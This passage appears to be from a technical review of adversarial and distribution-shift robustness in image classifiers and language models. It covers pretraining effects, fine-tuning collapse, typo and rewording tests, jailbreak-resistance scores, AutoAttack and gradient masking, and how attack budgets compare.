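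The training recipe matters too. When Liu and colleagues adversarially trained Swin-S without modern training techniques, its robust accuracy was 48.7%. Adding random image transformations, blended pairs of images, softened labels and weight averaging over time raised it to 55.6%. That gain is nearly as large as the gap between ViT-B and Swin-B. They considered some of these techniques unsuitable for older networks such as ResNets, so a newer architecture often comes with a newer recipe.

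Wenzel and colleagues' ranking has the same problem. DeiT is almost the same network as a plain ViT but was trained with a different recipe, and its error on shifted data was two points lower. They caution that they can't draw firm conclusions about architecture because each model had its own pretraining procedure, sometimes with different data. Studies also differ in attack budget, which Liu and colleagues blame for one conflict between earlier studies.

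### One architecture, different pretraining

Comparing versions of a single architecture avoids confusion from architectural differences. Goldblum and colleagues attacked several versions of ViT-B, none of them adversarially trained, with 20 steps of PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. The table shows the results, in per cent, alongside accuracy on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A.

| Network | Pretraining | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet, attacked |
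|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 79.2 | 14.9 | 9.5 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k labels | 84.5 | 43.2 | 6.9 |
| ViT-B | MAE, no labels | 83.4 | 36.2 | 31.7 |
| ViT-B | DINO, no labels | 83.4 | 35.3 | 36.6 |
| ViT-B | MoCo v3, no labels | 82.9 | 32.6 | 39.5 |
| ViT-B | CLIP, two billion image-text pairs | 85.2 | 46.6 | 28.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet labels | 83.9 | 41.9 | 37.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k labels | 85.9 | 60.8 | 34.1 |

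MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images, while DINO and MoCo v3 learn to give similar features to different views of the same image. All three used only ImageNet's photographs, but their ViT-B networks resisted the attack about five to six times as often as the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels. The label-trained vision transformers in this table fit Goldblum and colleagues' conclusion that vision transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks, but the MoCo v3 ViT-B did slightly better than either ConvNeXt.

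Goldblum and colleagues found that pretraining ViT-B with ImageNet-21k labels instead of ImageNet labels nearly tripled its accuracy on ImageNet-A and slightly lowered its accuracy under attack. ConvNeXt-B changed in the same directions. But when Liu and colleagues tested models with AutoAttack, the larger dataset made ViTs more resistant and Swin less resistant. They also found that plain ViTs were the most resistant of the ordinarily trained networks. The two studies didn't use the same weights, since Liu and colleagues' ImageNet-trained ViT-B had a clean accuracy of 75.8%, 3.4 points lower than Goldblum and colleagues' version. More data thus reliably improves robustness to natural shifts, but its effect on resistance to attacks varies.

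These differences were measured with weak attacks on undefended networks. Adversarial training has a much larger effect, and it also changes how a network performs on other tests. The next table gives the accuracies Liu and colleagues report for two architectures. The corruption column is 100 minus the mean corruption error, so higher is better.

| Network | Training | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches | Corruptions |
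|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | ordinary | 83.8 | 26.3 | 36.6 | 51.3 | 38.2 | 53.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k first | 85.8 | 30.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 48.8 | 59.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | adversarial | 77.1 | 16.5 | 12.2 | 56.8 | 43.6 | 38.8 |
| ViT-B | ordinary | 75.8 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 32.8 | 23.7 | 34.3 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k first | 84.6 | 27.4 | 44.5 | 56.8 | 43.0 | 57.5 |
| ViT-B | adversarial | 73.4 | 12.7 | 8.9 | 50.7 | 35.7 | 36.6 |

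Pretraining on more data improved the results in every column. Adversarial training improved accuracy on renditions and sketches in both architectures and lowered it on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. On corruptions, ConvNeXt-B lost 14 points with adversarial training, while ViT-B gained two. Architecture can therefore change the side effects of adversarial training. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacked images add variety to the training data, which a plain ViT needs more because fewer assumptions about images are built into its design.

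Pretraining improves robustness less when the adversarial training set is large. On ImageNet's 1.28 million images, Swin-B reached 57.3% robust accuracy when trained from random weights and 57.4% when trained from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k, although the pretrained network learned faster. Starting ViT-B from CLIP's weights lowered its robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%. But on the small datasets in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, pretraining ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet raised its mean accuracy from 54.7% to 66.0%.

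### Which shifts pretraining can help with

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) distinguish two reasons why a model fails on shifted data. The new data may contain something absent from the fine-tuning data, such as night-time photographs when the model was trained on daytime ones. Or the model may have learned a misleading cue from biased data, such as an indoor setting that usually appears with cats. They argue that pretraining can help with the first problem but not the second.

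Their theoretical argument uses logistic regression, a linear classifier with weights $w$. Suppose that the fine-tuning inputs vary only within a subspace $W$ of all possible inputs, and that the training loss has a minimum. Each step of gradient descent changes $w$ by a weighted sum of training inputs, so it can never change the part of $w$ that is perpendicular to $W$. With a suitable learning rate, training ends at

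$$\hat w=w^*+\mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}w_{\mathrm{init}}.$$

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is whatever the starting weights contained in directions that the data never used.

For example, suppose an image has two features, the animal's shape and the darkness of the scene, and every fine-tuning photograph has a darkness of 0. Fine-tuning sets the weight on shape to 2 from any starting point, but leaves the weight on darkness unchanged. That weight might be −3 with a random start and 0 with pretraining on varied photographs. Both models score 2 on a daytime cat with features (1, 0) and classify it correctly. On a night-time cat with features (1, 1), the pretrained model still scores 2, but the randomly initialized model scores −1 and is wrong. If the second feature were an indoor background that varied in the fine-tuning data, training would set its weight too,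 and both models would end up with the same bias.

Real networks aren't linear, and people usually stop fine-tuning while the starting weights still affect the result, so the theorem is only a guide. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea by altering ImageNet in four ways. They fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained ViT-B/32, then measured effective robustness relative to a ViT-B/32 trained from random weights.

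| Change between training and test data | Does the test contain anything new? | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| A tint that matched the label no longer does | No | Close to zero |
| Some classes become more or less common | No | Close to zero |
| Images have random tints | Yes | Substantial |
| Images are upside down | Yes | Substantial |

The same distinction appears in public models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained models with 78 trained on ImageNet alone. On ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, no pretrained model had an effective robustness above 1.8 points, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet-Sketch, some pretrained models had substantial effective robustness. Natural test sets usually mix familiar and unfamiliar images, so the researchers also trained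 a classifier to separate images that could pass for ImageNet photographs from those that couldn't. They report that the pattern seems to extend to these natural shifts.

This helps explain why a pretrained ResNet-50 still relied on the background in the Waterbirds experiment. A larger backbone wouldn't necessarily fix that, but better fine-tuning data might. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, a pretrained model fine-tuned on only 64 carefully balanced examples classified hair colour more robustly than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, a large but biased set of celebrity photographs.

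A theorem by Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggests why pretraining could matter for adversarial robustness, although they did not study attacks. Attackers can change an image in directions along which the fine-tuning images hardly vary. The starting weights may largely determine how a network responds to those changes, which would fit the wide range of results for ViT-B under attack.

### How fine-tuning can undo the benefit

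A model can gain robustness from a huge pretraining dataset and then lose it when someone adapts the model to a small one. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, measured this with eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, sketches and corrupted images:

1. Take a pretrained model that has also learned ImageNet's classes, and measure its accuracy on all eight sets.
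2. Fine-tune it on one of the sets for ten passes.
3. Measure the average change in accuracy on the other seven.
4. Repeat with each set in turn, starting again from the pretrained model, and average the changes.

The table adds those average changes to the models' starting accuracies. All the models are ViT-B/16 networks, and the figures are percentages.

| Pretraining data | Before fine-tuning | All weights | WiSE-FT | LoRA | Final layer only |
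|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.8 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 42.7 | 42.5 |
| ImageNet-21k | 56.6 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 54.5 | 56.3 |
| OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs | 60.6 | 22.6 | 42.5 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| LAION's two billion image-text pairs | 60.4 | 22.3 | 38.8 | 56.8 | 58.4 |

With full fine-tuning, the models that began as the most robust ended as the least robust by a wide margin. But when fine-tuning changed only the final layer or small LoRA matrices, the two models with the most pretraining data stayed more robust than the others. Changing only the final layer does tend to give lower accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Three of the eight sets are altered copies of the same ImageNet photographs. This overlap may inflate some of the small gains, but it can't explain a loss of 38 points.

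Hwang and colleagues tested several explanations for the collapse:

- CLIP's training method isn't enough to cause it. For a ViT-B/32 CLIP, the average loss was 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million pairs, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after two billion.
- Early overfitting doesn't seem to be the cause, because the models that collapsed learned the new data more slowly than the ImageNet-21k model.
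- The unusual style of sketches and cartoons isn't necessary. Fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet validation photographs had a similar effect.
- The size of the fine-tuning set matters a great deal. When they fine-tuned a CLIP model on smaller and smaller parts of ImageNet's training set, accuracy fell on both ImageNet and the shifted sets.

The last result helps reconcile this study with the milder finding of Wortsman and colleagues, in which full fine-tuning on all of ImageNet lowered CLIP's accuracy under natural shifts by less than five points. It also shows that the small datasets damaged the model's general ability as well as its robustness.

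Unsuitable training settings could contribute to the collapse. Hwang and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model in their main tests, whereas Goldblum and colleagues found that CLIP's best learning rate on ImageNet was a tenth of MAE's. But the collapse also occurred with a much smaller learning rate. During fine-tuning, the features of the two models with the most pretraining data changed more than the other models' features, especially in the early layers. Researchers don't yet know why more pretraining data makes a network so easy to disrupt.

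### Newer backbones

Several 2026 studies of newer backbones cover one narrow task, detecting fake or edited images. They use DINOv3, a successor to DINO trained on about 1.7 billion unlabeled images. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) reports that DINOv3 models located edited regions best under every type of image degradation it tested. The large version also scored higher than the small one, averaging 0.85 out of 1 across four test sets, compared with 0.71.

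*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) froze several backbones and trained the same kind of final classifier on each. DINOv3 did best, averaging 98.8% on images from five generators that the classifier hadn't seen in training. The paper suggests that DINOv3 tolerates blur and rescaling because its pretraining trained it to match different views of an image, but this comparison doesn't isolate that cause. Neither the result on unseen generators nor the tolerance of blur and rescaling concerns deliberate attacks on the network.

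DINOv3 could also make architectures easier to compare. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) reports that DINOv3 includes ConvNeXt networks of four sizes, trained to imitate a seven-billion-parameter transformer. Researchers could test these against transformers trained to imitate the same model. The two groups would share much more of their pretraining than the public weights in the earlier comparisons did.

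## Are the same relations found in language models?

Some of the same relations seem to hold in language models. Models that do better on adversarially altered sentences also tend to do better on unusual writing styles, but general ability could explain this. No study yet seems to have tested the same current models on attacks aimed at each one, on accidental errors and on a real change of domain, and then corrected for accuracy on ordinary text.

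### What counts as a small change to a sentence

An attacker of images has a budget in pixel values. Text has no agreed equivalent. Changing one letter can turn "now" into "not" and reverse the right answer, while a complete rewording may leave it the same. Researchers therefore replace the ball around an image with a set $A(x)$ of rewrites that should all have the same correct answer $y$, and robust accuracy becomes

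$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x'\in A(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big].$$

Each study chooses its own $A(x)$, which might contain synonyms, misspellings or short irrelevant prefixes. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists the lack of standard definitions and common metrics among the field's main problems.

The three kinds of change look like this in text:

- **Adversarial rewording.** An instruction to classify the "emotion" of a sentence asks for its "sentiment" instead, or becomes "Clasify th3 3motion of th1s s3nt3nc3". Both examples come from Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*. An attack program looks for changes like these that make a model fail.
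- **Accidental typos.** A question about why ice "meltde" faster on metal has two letters swapped. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, add such errors to randomly chosen words, without regard to the model.
- **Domain shift.** A model trained on reviews of appliances has to judge reviews of hotels, an example from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*.

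In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked whether the rewrites kept the right answer. A language model judged 100 examples of each change on each benchmark, and three experts labelled smaller samples of the riskiest changes. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases.

Domain shift is hard to test in language models because developers train them on much of the web and often don't disclose the data, so outsiders can't tell which domains are new to a model. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* that test questions may have leaked into the training data. Wang and colleagues used datasets released in 2022 because ChatGPT's training data reportedly ended in 2021. They called these datasets "out-of-example" rather than claiming that the domains were unfamiliar.

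Jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden output from a model, need a separate score because they test whether the model still refuses, not whether it answers correctly. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on adversarial sentences and resistance to jailbreaks in 121 language models. Among the 20 models with the highest overall scores, the correlation between the two is only about 0.05, calculated from the published figures.

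### Early evidence

In early 2023, Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT with nine other models, without training any of them on the tasks. The adversarial tests came mainly from AdvGLUE, a set of altered sentences for tasks such as judging sentiment. The domain-shift tests used product reviews from Flipkart, an online shop, and medical cases from DDXPlus. ChatGPT did best on every adversarial classification task and on the medical cases, and tied for best on the reviews.

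Across the ten models, the rank correlation between average adversarial performance and performance under domain shift is about 0.8 for the medical cases and 0.5 for the reviews. Some of this correlation only reflects the difference between models that could do the tasks and models that couldn't. GPT-J and BLOOM, two models of very different sizes, had identical scores on seven of the eight tests, mostly close to chance, so both may have been giving the same answer to almost every question. The tests were also small, with 100 medical cases and between 78 and 148 sentences in each AdvGLUE task.

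Yang and colleagues asked whether a method designed for one kind of robustness also helps with the other. They used three open models: LLaMA2-7b, LLaMA2-13b and Mixtral 8x7b. Both methods work through prompts alone:

- AHP (Analytic Hierarchy Process) is meant for attacks. The model looks for suspicious text, removes it, checks the result and then answers.
- ICR (In-Context Rewriting) is meant for unfamiliar data. The model sees examples of ordinary inputs and rewrites the new input in their style.

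Each cell below gives percentage accuracy with no method, with AHP and with ICR. PromptRobust and AdvGLUE++ are adversarial tests.

| Model | PromptRobust | AdvGLUE++ | Flipkart | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b | 70.7 / 61.5 / 70.3 | 44.1 / 45.3 / 51.7 | 71.3 / 77.3 / 67.3 | 14.0 / 13.5 / 16.0 |
| LLaMA2-13b | 77.4 / 58.3 / 80.9 | 50.0 / 42.8 / 48.8 | 75.7 / 80.5 / 75.2 | 21.0 / 19.5 / 16.0 |
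| Mixtral 8x7b | 80.2 / 85.5 / 69.2 | 49.6 / 48.4 / 55.4 | 80.7 / 84.7 / 85.0 | 37.0 / 43.6 / 41.0 |

(The paper prints 60.0% for LLaMA2-7b with ICR on DDXPlus. This is probably a misprint, since the recall beside it is 16.0% and the two figures agree everywhere else in that table.)

AHP raised accuracy on Flipkart for all three models, although its designers meant it as a defense against attacks, and it lowered both LLaMA2 models' accuracy on PromptRobust. ICR helped two of the three models on AdvGLUE++ but slightly hurt both LLaMA2 models on Flipkart. One cause of harm is that rewriting an input can change its correct answer. Yang and colleagues noticed that the models often made sentences more neutral or positive, which is a serious problem when the task is to judge sentiment.

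One study measured the relation between the two kinds of robustness by rescaling each test so that the worst method scored 0 and the best scored 1. It then plotted adversarial scores against scores on unfamiliar data and used the slope of the fitted line as the correlation. It reports a neutral relation for LLaMA2-7b, a negative one for LLaMA2-13b and a positive one for Mixtral.

This is very little evidence for a difference between models. Repeating the calculation with the figures in the table gives slopes of about 0, −0.6 and +0.1, so Mixtral's is barely distinguishable from zero. The rescaling also inflates small differences. For LLaMA2-13b, a gap of five cases on DDXPlus counts as much as a gap of 23 points on PromptRobust. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the negative result to AHP's failure on that one benchmark. Mixtral also differs from the LLaMA2 models in both architecture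 and size, and comparing three models can't separate the two effects. The tests of image classifiers mostly measured whether the model that is better at one thing is also better at another, which a slope across prompting methods within a single model can't show.

### The comparison of 121 models

Deniz and colleagues compared adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness across many models. Their adversarial score combines AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. Their out-of-distribution score comes from sentiment texts rewritten in styles such as Shakespearean or biblical English, or altered with typos and extra spaces. The two scores had a correlation of 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.83. The table shows scores for some of the models on a scale from 0 to 100.

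| Model | Adversarial sentences | Restyled text | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2 | 91.6 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.6 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.8 | 86.5 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.6 | 88.6 | 47.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.6 | 88.1 | 98.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 79.4 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 2.6 | 10.0 | 43.9 |

The correlation is less informative than it looks. Every model received the same stored sentences, so the adversarial test doesn't search for each model's own weaknesses as PGD does with images. It is closer to an unusually difficult corruption test. The other test changes the style of the text but not its domain, and both tests include sentiment classification. Deniz and colleagues also didn't correct for accuracy on the original sentences. Among the 20 highest-ranked models, the correlation falls to about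 0.5, so part of the overall figure comes from the gap between strong and weak models.

In the last row of the table, the adversarial score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 56.9 to 2.6 after distillation, which here meant training it on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Deniz and colleagues argue that the smaller model learns to copy its teacher's exact wording with too much confidence, so small changes to the input easily disrupt its predictions. On 50 adversarial prompts, the distilled model's internal features were almost unrelated to those of the original Llama model.

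But the AdvGLUE tasks have only two or three possible answers, so random guessing would score far above 2.6. Most of the responses probably contained no usable answer. Deniz and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have cut off the model's written reasoning before it reached an answer. Not all models distilled from R1 fail this way, since one based on Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 on adversarial sentences and 86.4 on restyled text. A model that fails to give usable answers scores badly on both tests, which strengthens the correlation between them but is weak evidence about robustness.

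### Is it mostly accuracy again?

With images, much of the apparent link between kinds of robustness disappeared once researchers corrected for standard accuracy. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy had a similarly strong influence in language models. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions with different wording, worked examples, sampling settings or added noise. They counted a model as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure of robustness.

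Some link between accuracy and consistency is unavoidable, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. But chance explains only part of the link. A model that was right 95% of the time, independently on each version, would get all 24 versions right on only 29% of questions. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the models were 95–97% accurate and consistent on 81–94% of reviews.

The 92.4% figure combines easy datasets such as IMDB with graduate-level science questions, so it mostly shows that models are more consistent on easier tasks, not that equally accurate models are equally robust. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues caution that their conclusion may not extend to strong attacks.

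### Different changes, larger models and reasoning

Even harmless-looking changes don't all affect the same models. Romanou and colleagues applied several kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average loss, in percentage points, from the most damaging change of each kind. Padding adds characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

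| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 lost the least from padding and the most from paraphrasing. Across the study's eight models, the rank correlation between losses from word-level changes and losses from padding is only about 0.3, but eight models are too few to measure it well. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. The small losses from paraphrasing may be misleading, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer.

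Robustness improves with model size, but with diminishing returns. In Deniz and colleagues' results, Qwen3.5's score on adversarial sentences rose from 52.2 at 0.8 billion parameters to 65.1 at 4 billion, but only to 69.8 at 27 billion. Its scores on restyled text at the same sizes were 66.4, 82.4 and 86.5. Size helps less reliably when an attacker targets each model separately. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found that larger classifiers were not consistently harder to attack unless they had received safety training. On a separate test of refusal, larger safety-trained models resisted better, which is another reason to keep the two measures apart.

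Typos reduce accuracy most in tasks with several steps. Zhu and colleagues altered a tenth of the words in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when they replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys, and to 56.9% when they swapped adjacent characters. Adding fillers such as "um" left it at 84.0%. They attribute the difference to typos splitting familiar words into rare fragments, whereas fillers leave the other words whole. Some of the loss may not reflect a lack of robustness, because failures came mostly from damaged numbers, and a typo in a number can change the problem itself. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) also reports larger losses on reasoning than on simpler classification, across several languages.

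Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably make language models more robust to typos or word changes. Across four benchmarks, the same keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it on. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning, the average loss from word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

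The form of a model's reasoning may matter more under attack. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that reason in written steps with others that reason in hidden numerical states. On maths problems, the models with written steps kept far more of their accuracy when given either prefixes optimised for each model or a fixed set of distracting sentences. The same models were therefore more robust in both tests, but they also differed from the others in training, and the study didn't include a change of domain.

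## What makes robustness scores hard to compare?

A robustness score depends on the attack, the budget, the test images, the model's training data and how researchers combine several results. The score doesn't show these choices, yet any of them can change which of two models scores higher.

### Weak attacks and gradient masking

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. This distorts comparisons because the error varies between models. Some networks stop a particular attack from working without being any harder to fool. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which the gradient the attacker follows is zero or misleading.

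Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how this can happen. Let $z_i$ be the network's score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability it computes from the scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which PGD normally follows, is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class $y$, $p_y$ is close to 1, and the other probabilities and the whole expression are close to 0. If the correct class's score is 120 higher than every other class's, the other probabilities are around $10^{-52}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to move in. Dividing all the scores by 10 cuts the lead to 12 and restores the gradient without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein rescaled the scores of a published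 CIFAR-10 network whose gradients were almost all zero, and this was enough to make PGD effective.

Their remedy is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD-CE** is a form of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and then continues from the best point found so far.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** searches in the same way but follows a different loss, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
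- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it.

The DLR loss avoids the scaling problem by dividing one difference between scores by another. In its basic form it is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. Scores of 12, 6 and 2 give −0.6, and so do scores of 120, 60 and 20.

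AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network labels it correctly under all of its four attacks. The table shows Croce and Hein's results, in per cent, for five CIFAR-10 networks at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 8/255. Each network is named after the first author listed on the paper that introduced it.

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
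|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, 2018 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon, 2019 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Wang, 2019 | 92.8 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 | 66.9 |
| Xiao, 2020 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang, 2020 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0 | 0 | 35.8 | 0 | 31.4 |

The Pang network ranks first and the Mądry network fourth with APGD-CE alone, but with all four attacks the Mądry network ranks first and the Pang network last. This matters for GRACE, the CLIP method described earlier, because its evaluation used only APGD-CE. Targeted APGD-DLR was the most reliable single attack, but even it overstated the Xiao network's accuracy by 14 points.

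AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 networks without random components, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. When a defence uses randomness, its gradient changes from one run to the next, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients before each attack step. Accuracy then fell below the published figure in all nine evaluations of such defences, by more than 10 points in seven.

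Scores also depend on how an evaluation combines its attacks. According to its appendix, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* switches to the next attack in its list with each test image, so each image apparently faces only one of the four attacks. The resulting score is close to the average of the four separate scores. For the networks above, that average would be 46.7% for Mądry and 48.8% for Wang, the reverse of their ranking under the full ensemble. The error is probably smaller for the networks in that study, because they all had adversarial training and the attacks tend to give more similar results on such networks.

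AutoAttack is a minimum test, and an attack designed for a specific defence may be stronger. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack for a public ranking but invites outside researchers to submit stronger attacks, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that it overestimates a defence's robustness. As *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains, the ranking therefore lists both the AutoAttack result and the best-known robust accuracy for each defence. The best-known robust accuracy is safer to quote.

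### What a budget allows

Two studies can use equally strong attacks and still not be comparable, because their budgets allow different changes. For an input with $n$ values, the two most common norms are related by

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt n\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker reaches the upper limit by changing every value by the full $\varepsilon$. For a 224 by 224 colour image, $\sqrt n$ is about 388, so a budget of 4/255 gives the earlier figure of 6.1. The next table applies the formula to common budgets. Its last column shows the largest $\ell_\infty$ budget that fits inside the $\ell_2$ budget, $\varepsilon_2/\sqrt n$, in brightness steps out of 255.

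| Image size | Common $\ell_\infty$ budget | Largest $\ell_2$ change it allows | Common $\ell_2$ budget | $\ell_\infty$ steps it fully covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 4/255 | 6.1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 4/255 | 6.1 | 3 | 2.0 |

A network that resists every $\ell_2$ change up to 2 on a large image also resists every $\ell_\infty$ change up to 1.3/255, but not necessarily changes of 4/255. The reverse guarantee is much weaker, since resisting every $\ell_\infty$ change up to 4/255 only guarantees resistance to $\ell_2$ changes up to 0.016. Budgets for the same norm also differ between datasets. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget on MNIST is 0.3, almost ten times that on CIFAR-10, because MNIST's black-and-white digits can still be recognized after larger changes.

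Resizing changes what an $\ell_2$ budget means. Enlarging a CIFAR image from 32 to 224 pixels wide, as in the transfer experiments described earlier, turns each pixel into a 7 by 7 block. This multiplies the $\ell_2$ length of a change by 7 and its $\ell_1$ length by 49, but leaves its $\ell_\infty$ size the same. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on the small image therefore corresponds to 3.5 on the large one. For changes to whole blocks, a study that attacks the enlarged image with a budget of 2 is less demanding than one that attacks the original with 0.5, even though its budget is four times as large. However, attacks on the enlarged image can also use fine patterns inside the blocks, which are impossible in the small image, so each test allows some changes that the other doesn't.

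Shrinking an image has the opposite effect. If a program reduces a photograph from 448 to 224 pixels wide by averaging blocks of four pixels, an $\ell_2$ change of 2 in the photograph becomes a change of at most 1 in the network's input. Researchers therefore have to say whether the attack comes before or after resizing.

The scale of the pixel values can cause a similar confusion. Many networks subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation, which is about 0.22 for ImageNet when pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attack with a budget of 4/255 applied after that division can change the original picture by less than one brightness step. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* avoids this by making the rescaling part of the network, so the attack works on ordinary pixel values.

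Even when budgets are in the same units, a score at one budget doesn't show how accurate a model is at others. In Croce and Hein's tests, a network with a random component scored 91% on clean images, 48.0% at a budget of 4/255 and 9.9% at 8/255. Liu and colleagues therefore used robustness curves, which plot accuracy against the budget, as the main criterion in ARES-Bench. Corruptions and other shifts also need to be tested at several levels. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's lead at one level of a shift may disappear at a slightly stronger level, and that large pretrained models are also brittle in this way.

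### Test sets that a model helped to build

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, and this filtering changes how accuracy on it relates to accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. Taori and colleagues plotted one against the other for the same 200 classes, and the trend bends sharply at the ResNet-50's accuracy on the ordinary images. Less accurate models score close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on the ordinary images comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

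Filtering a test set this way magnifies small differences in accuracy. Suppose a ResNet-50 labels 760 of 1,000 photographs correctly and the test set keeps only the other 240. The ResNet-50 scores zero on the filtered set, and a network that makes mostly the same mistakes scores little more. If a better network gets 10 more of the 1,000 photographs right, all of them among the 240, its ordinary accuracy is 1 point higher and its score on the filtered set is 4.2 points higher. Scores on ImageNet-A rise even more steeply with ordinary accuracy, perhaps because it includes only a small part of the photographs that passed the filter.

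A single straight-line baseline would therefore make many strong models look effectively robust on ImageNet-A just because they lie beyond the bend. Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines on each side of the bend. ImageNet-A can also dominate an average over several shifts, because strong models differ much more on it than on ImageNetV2.

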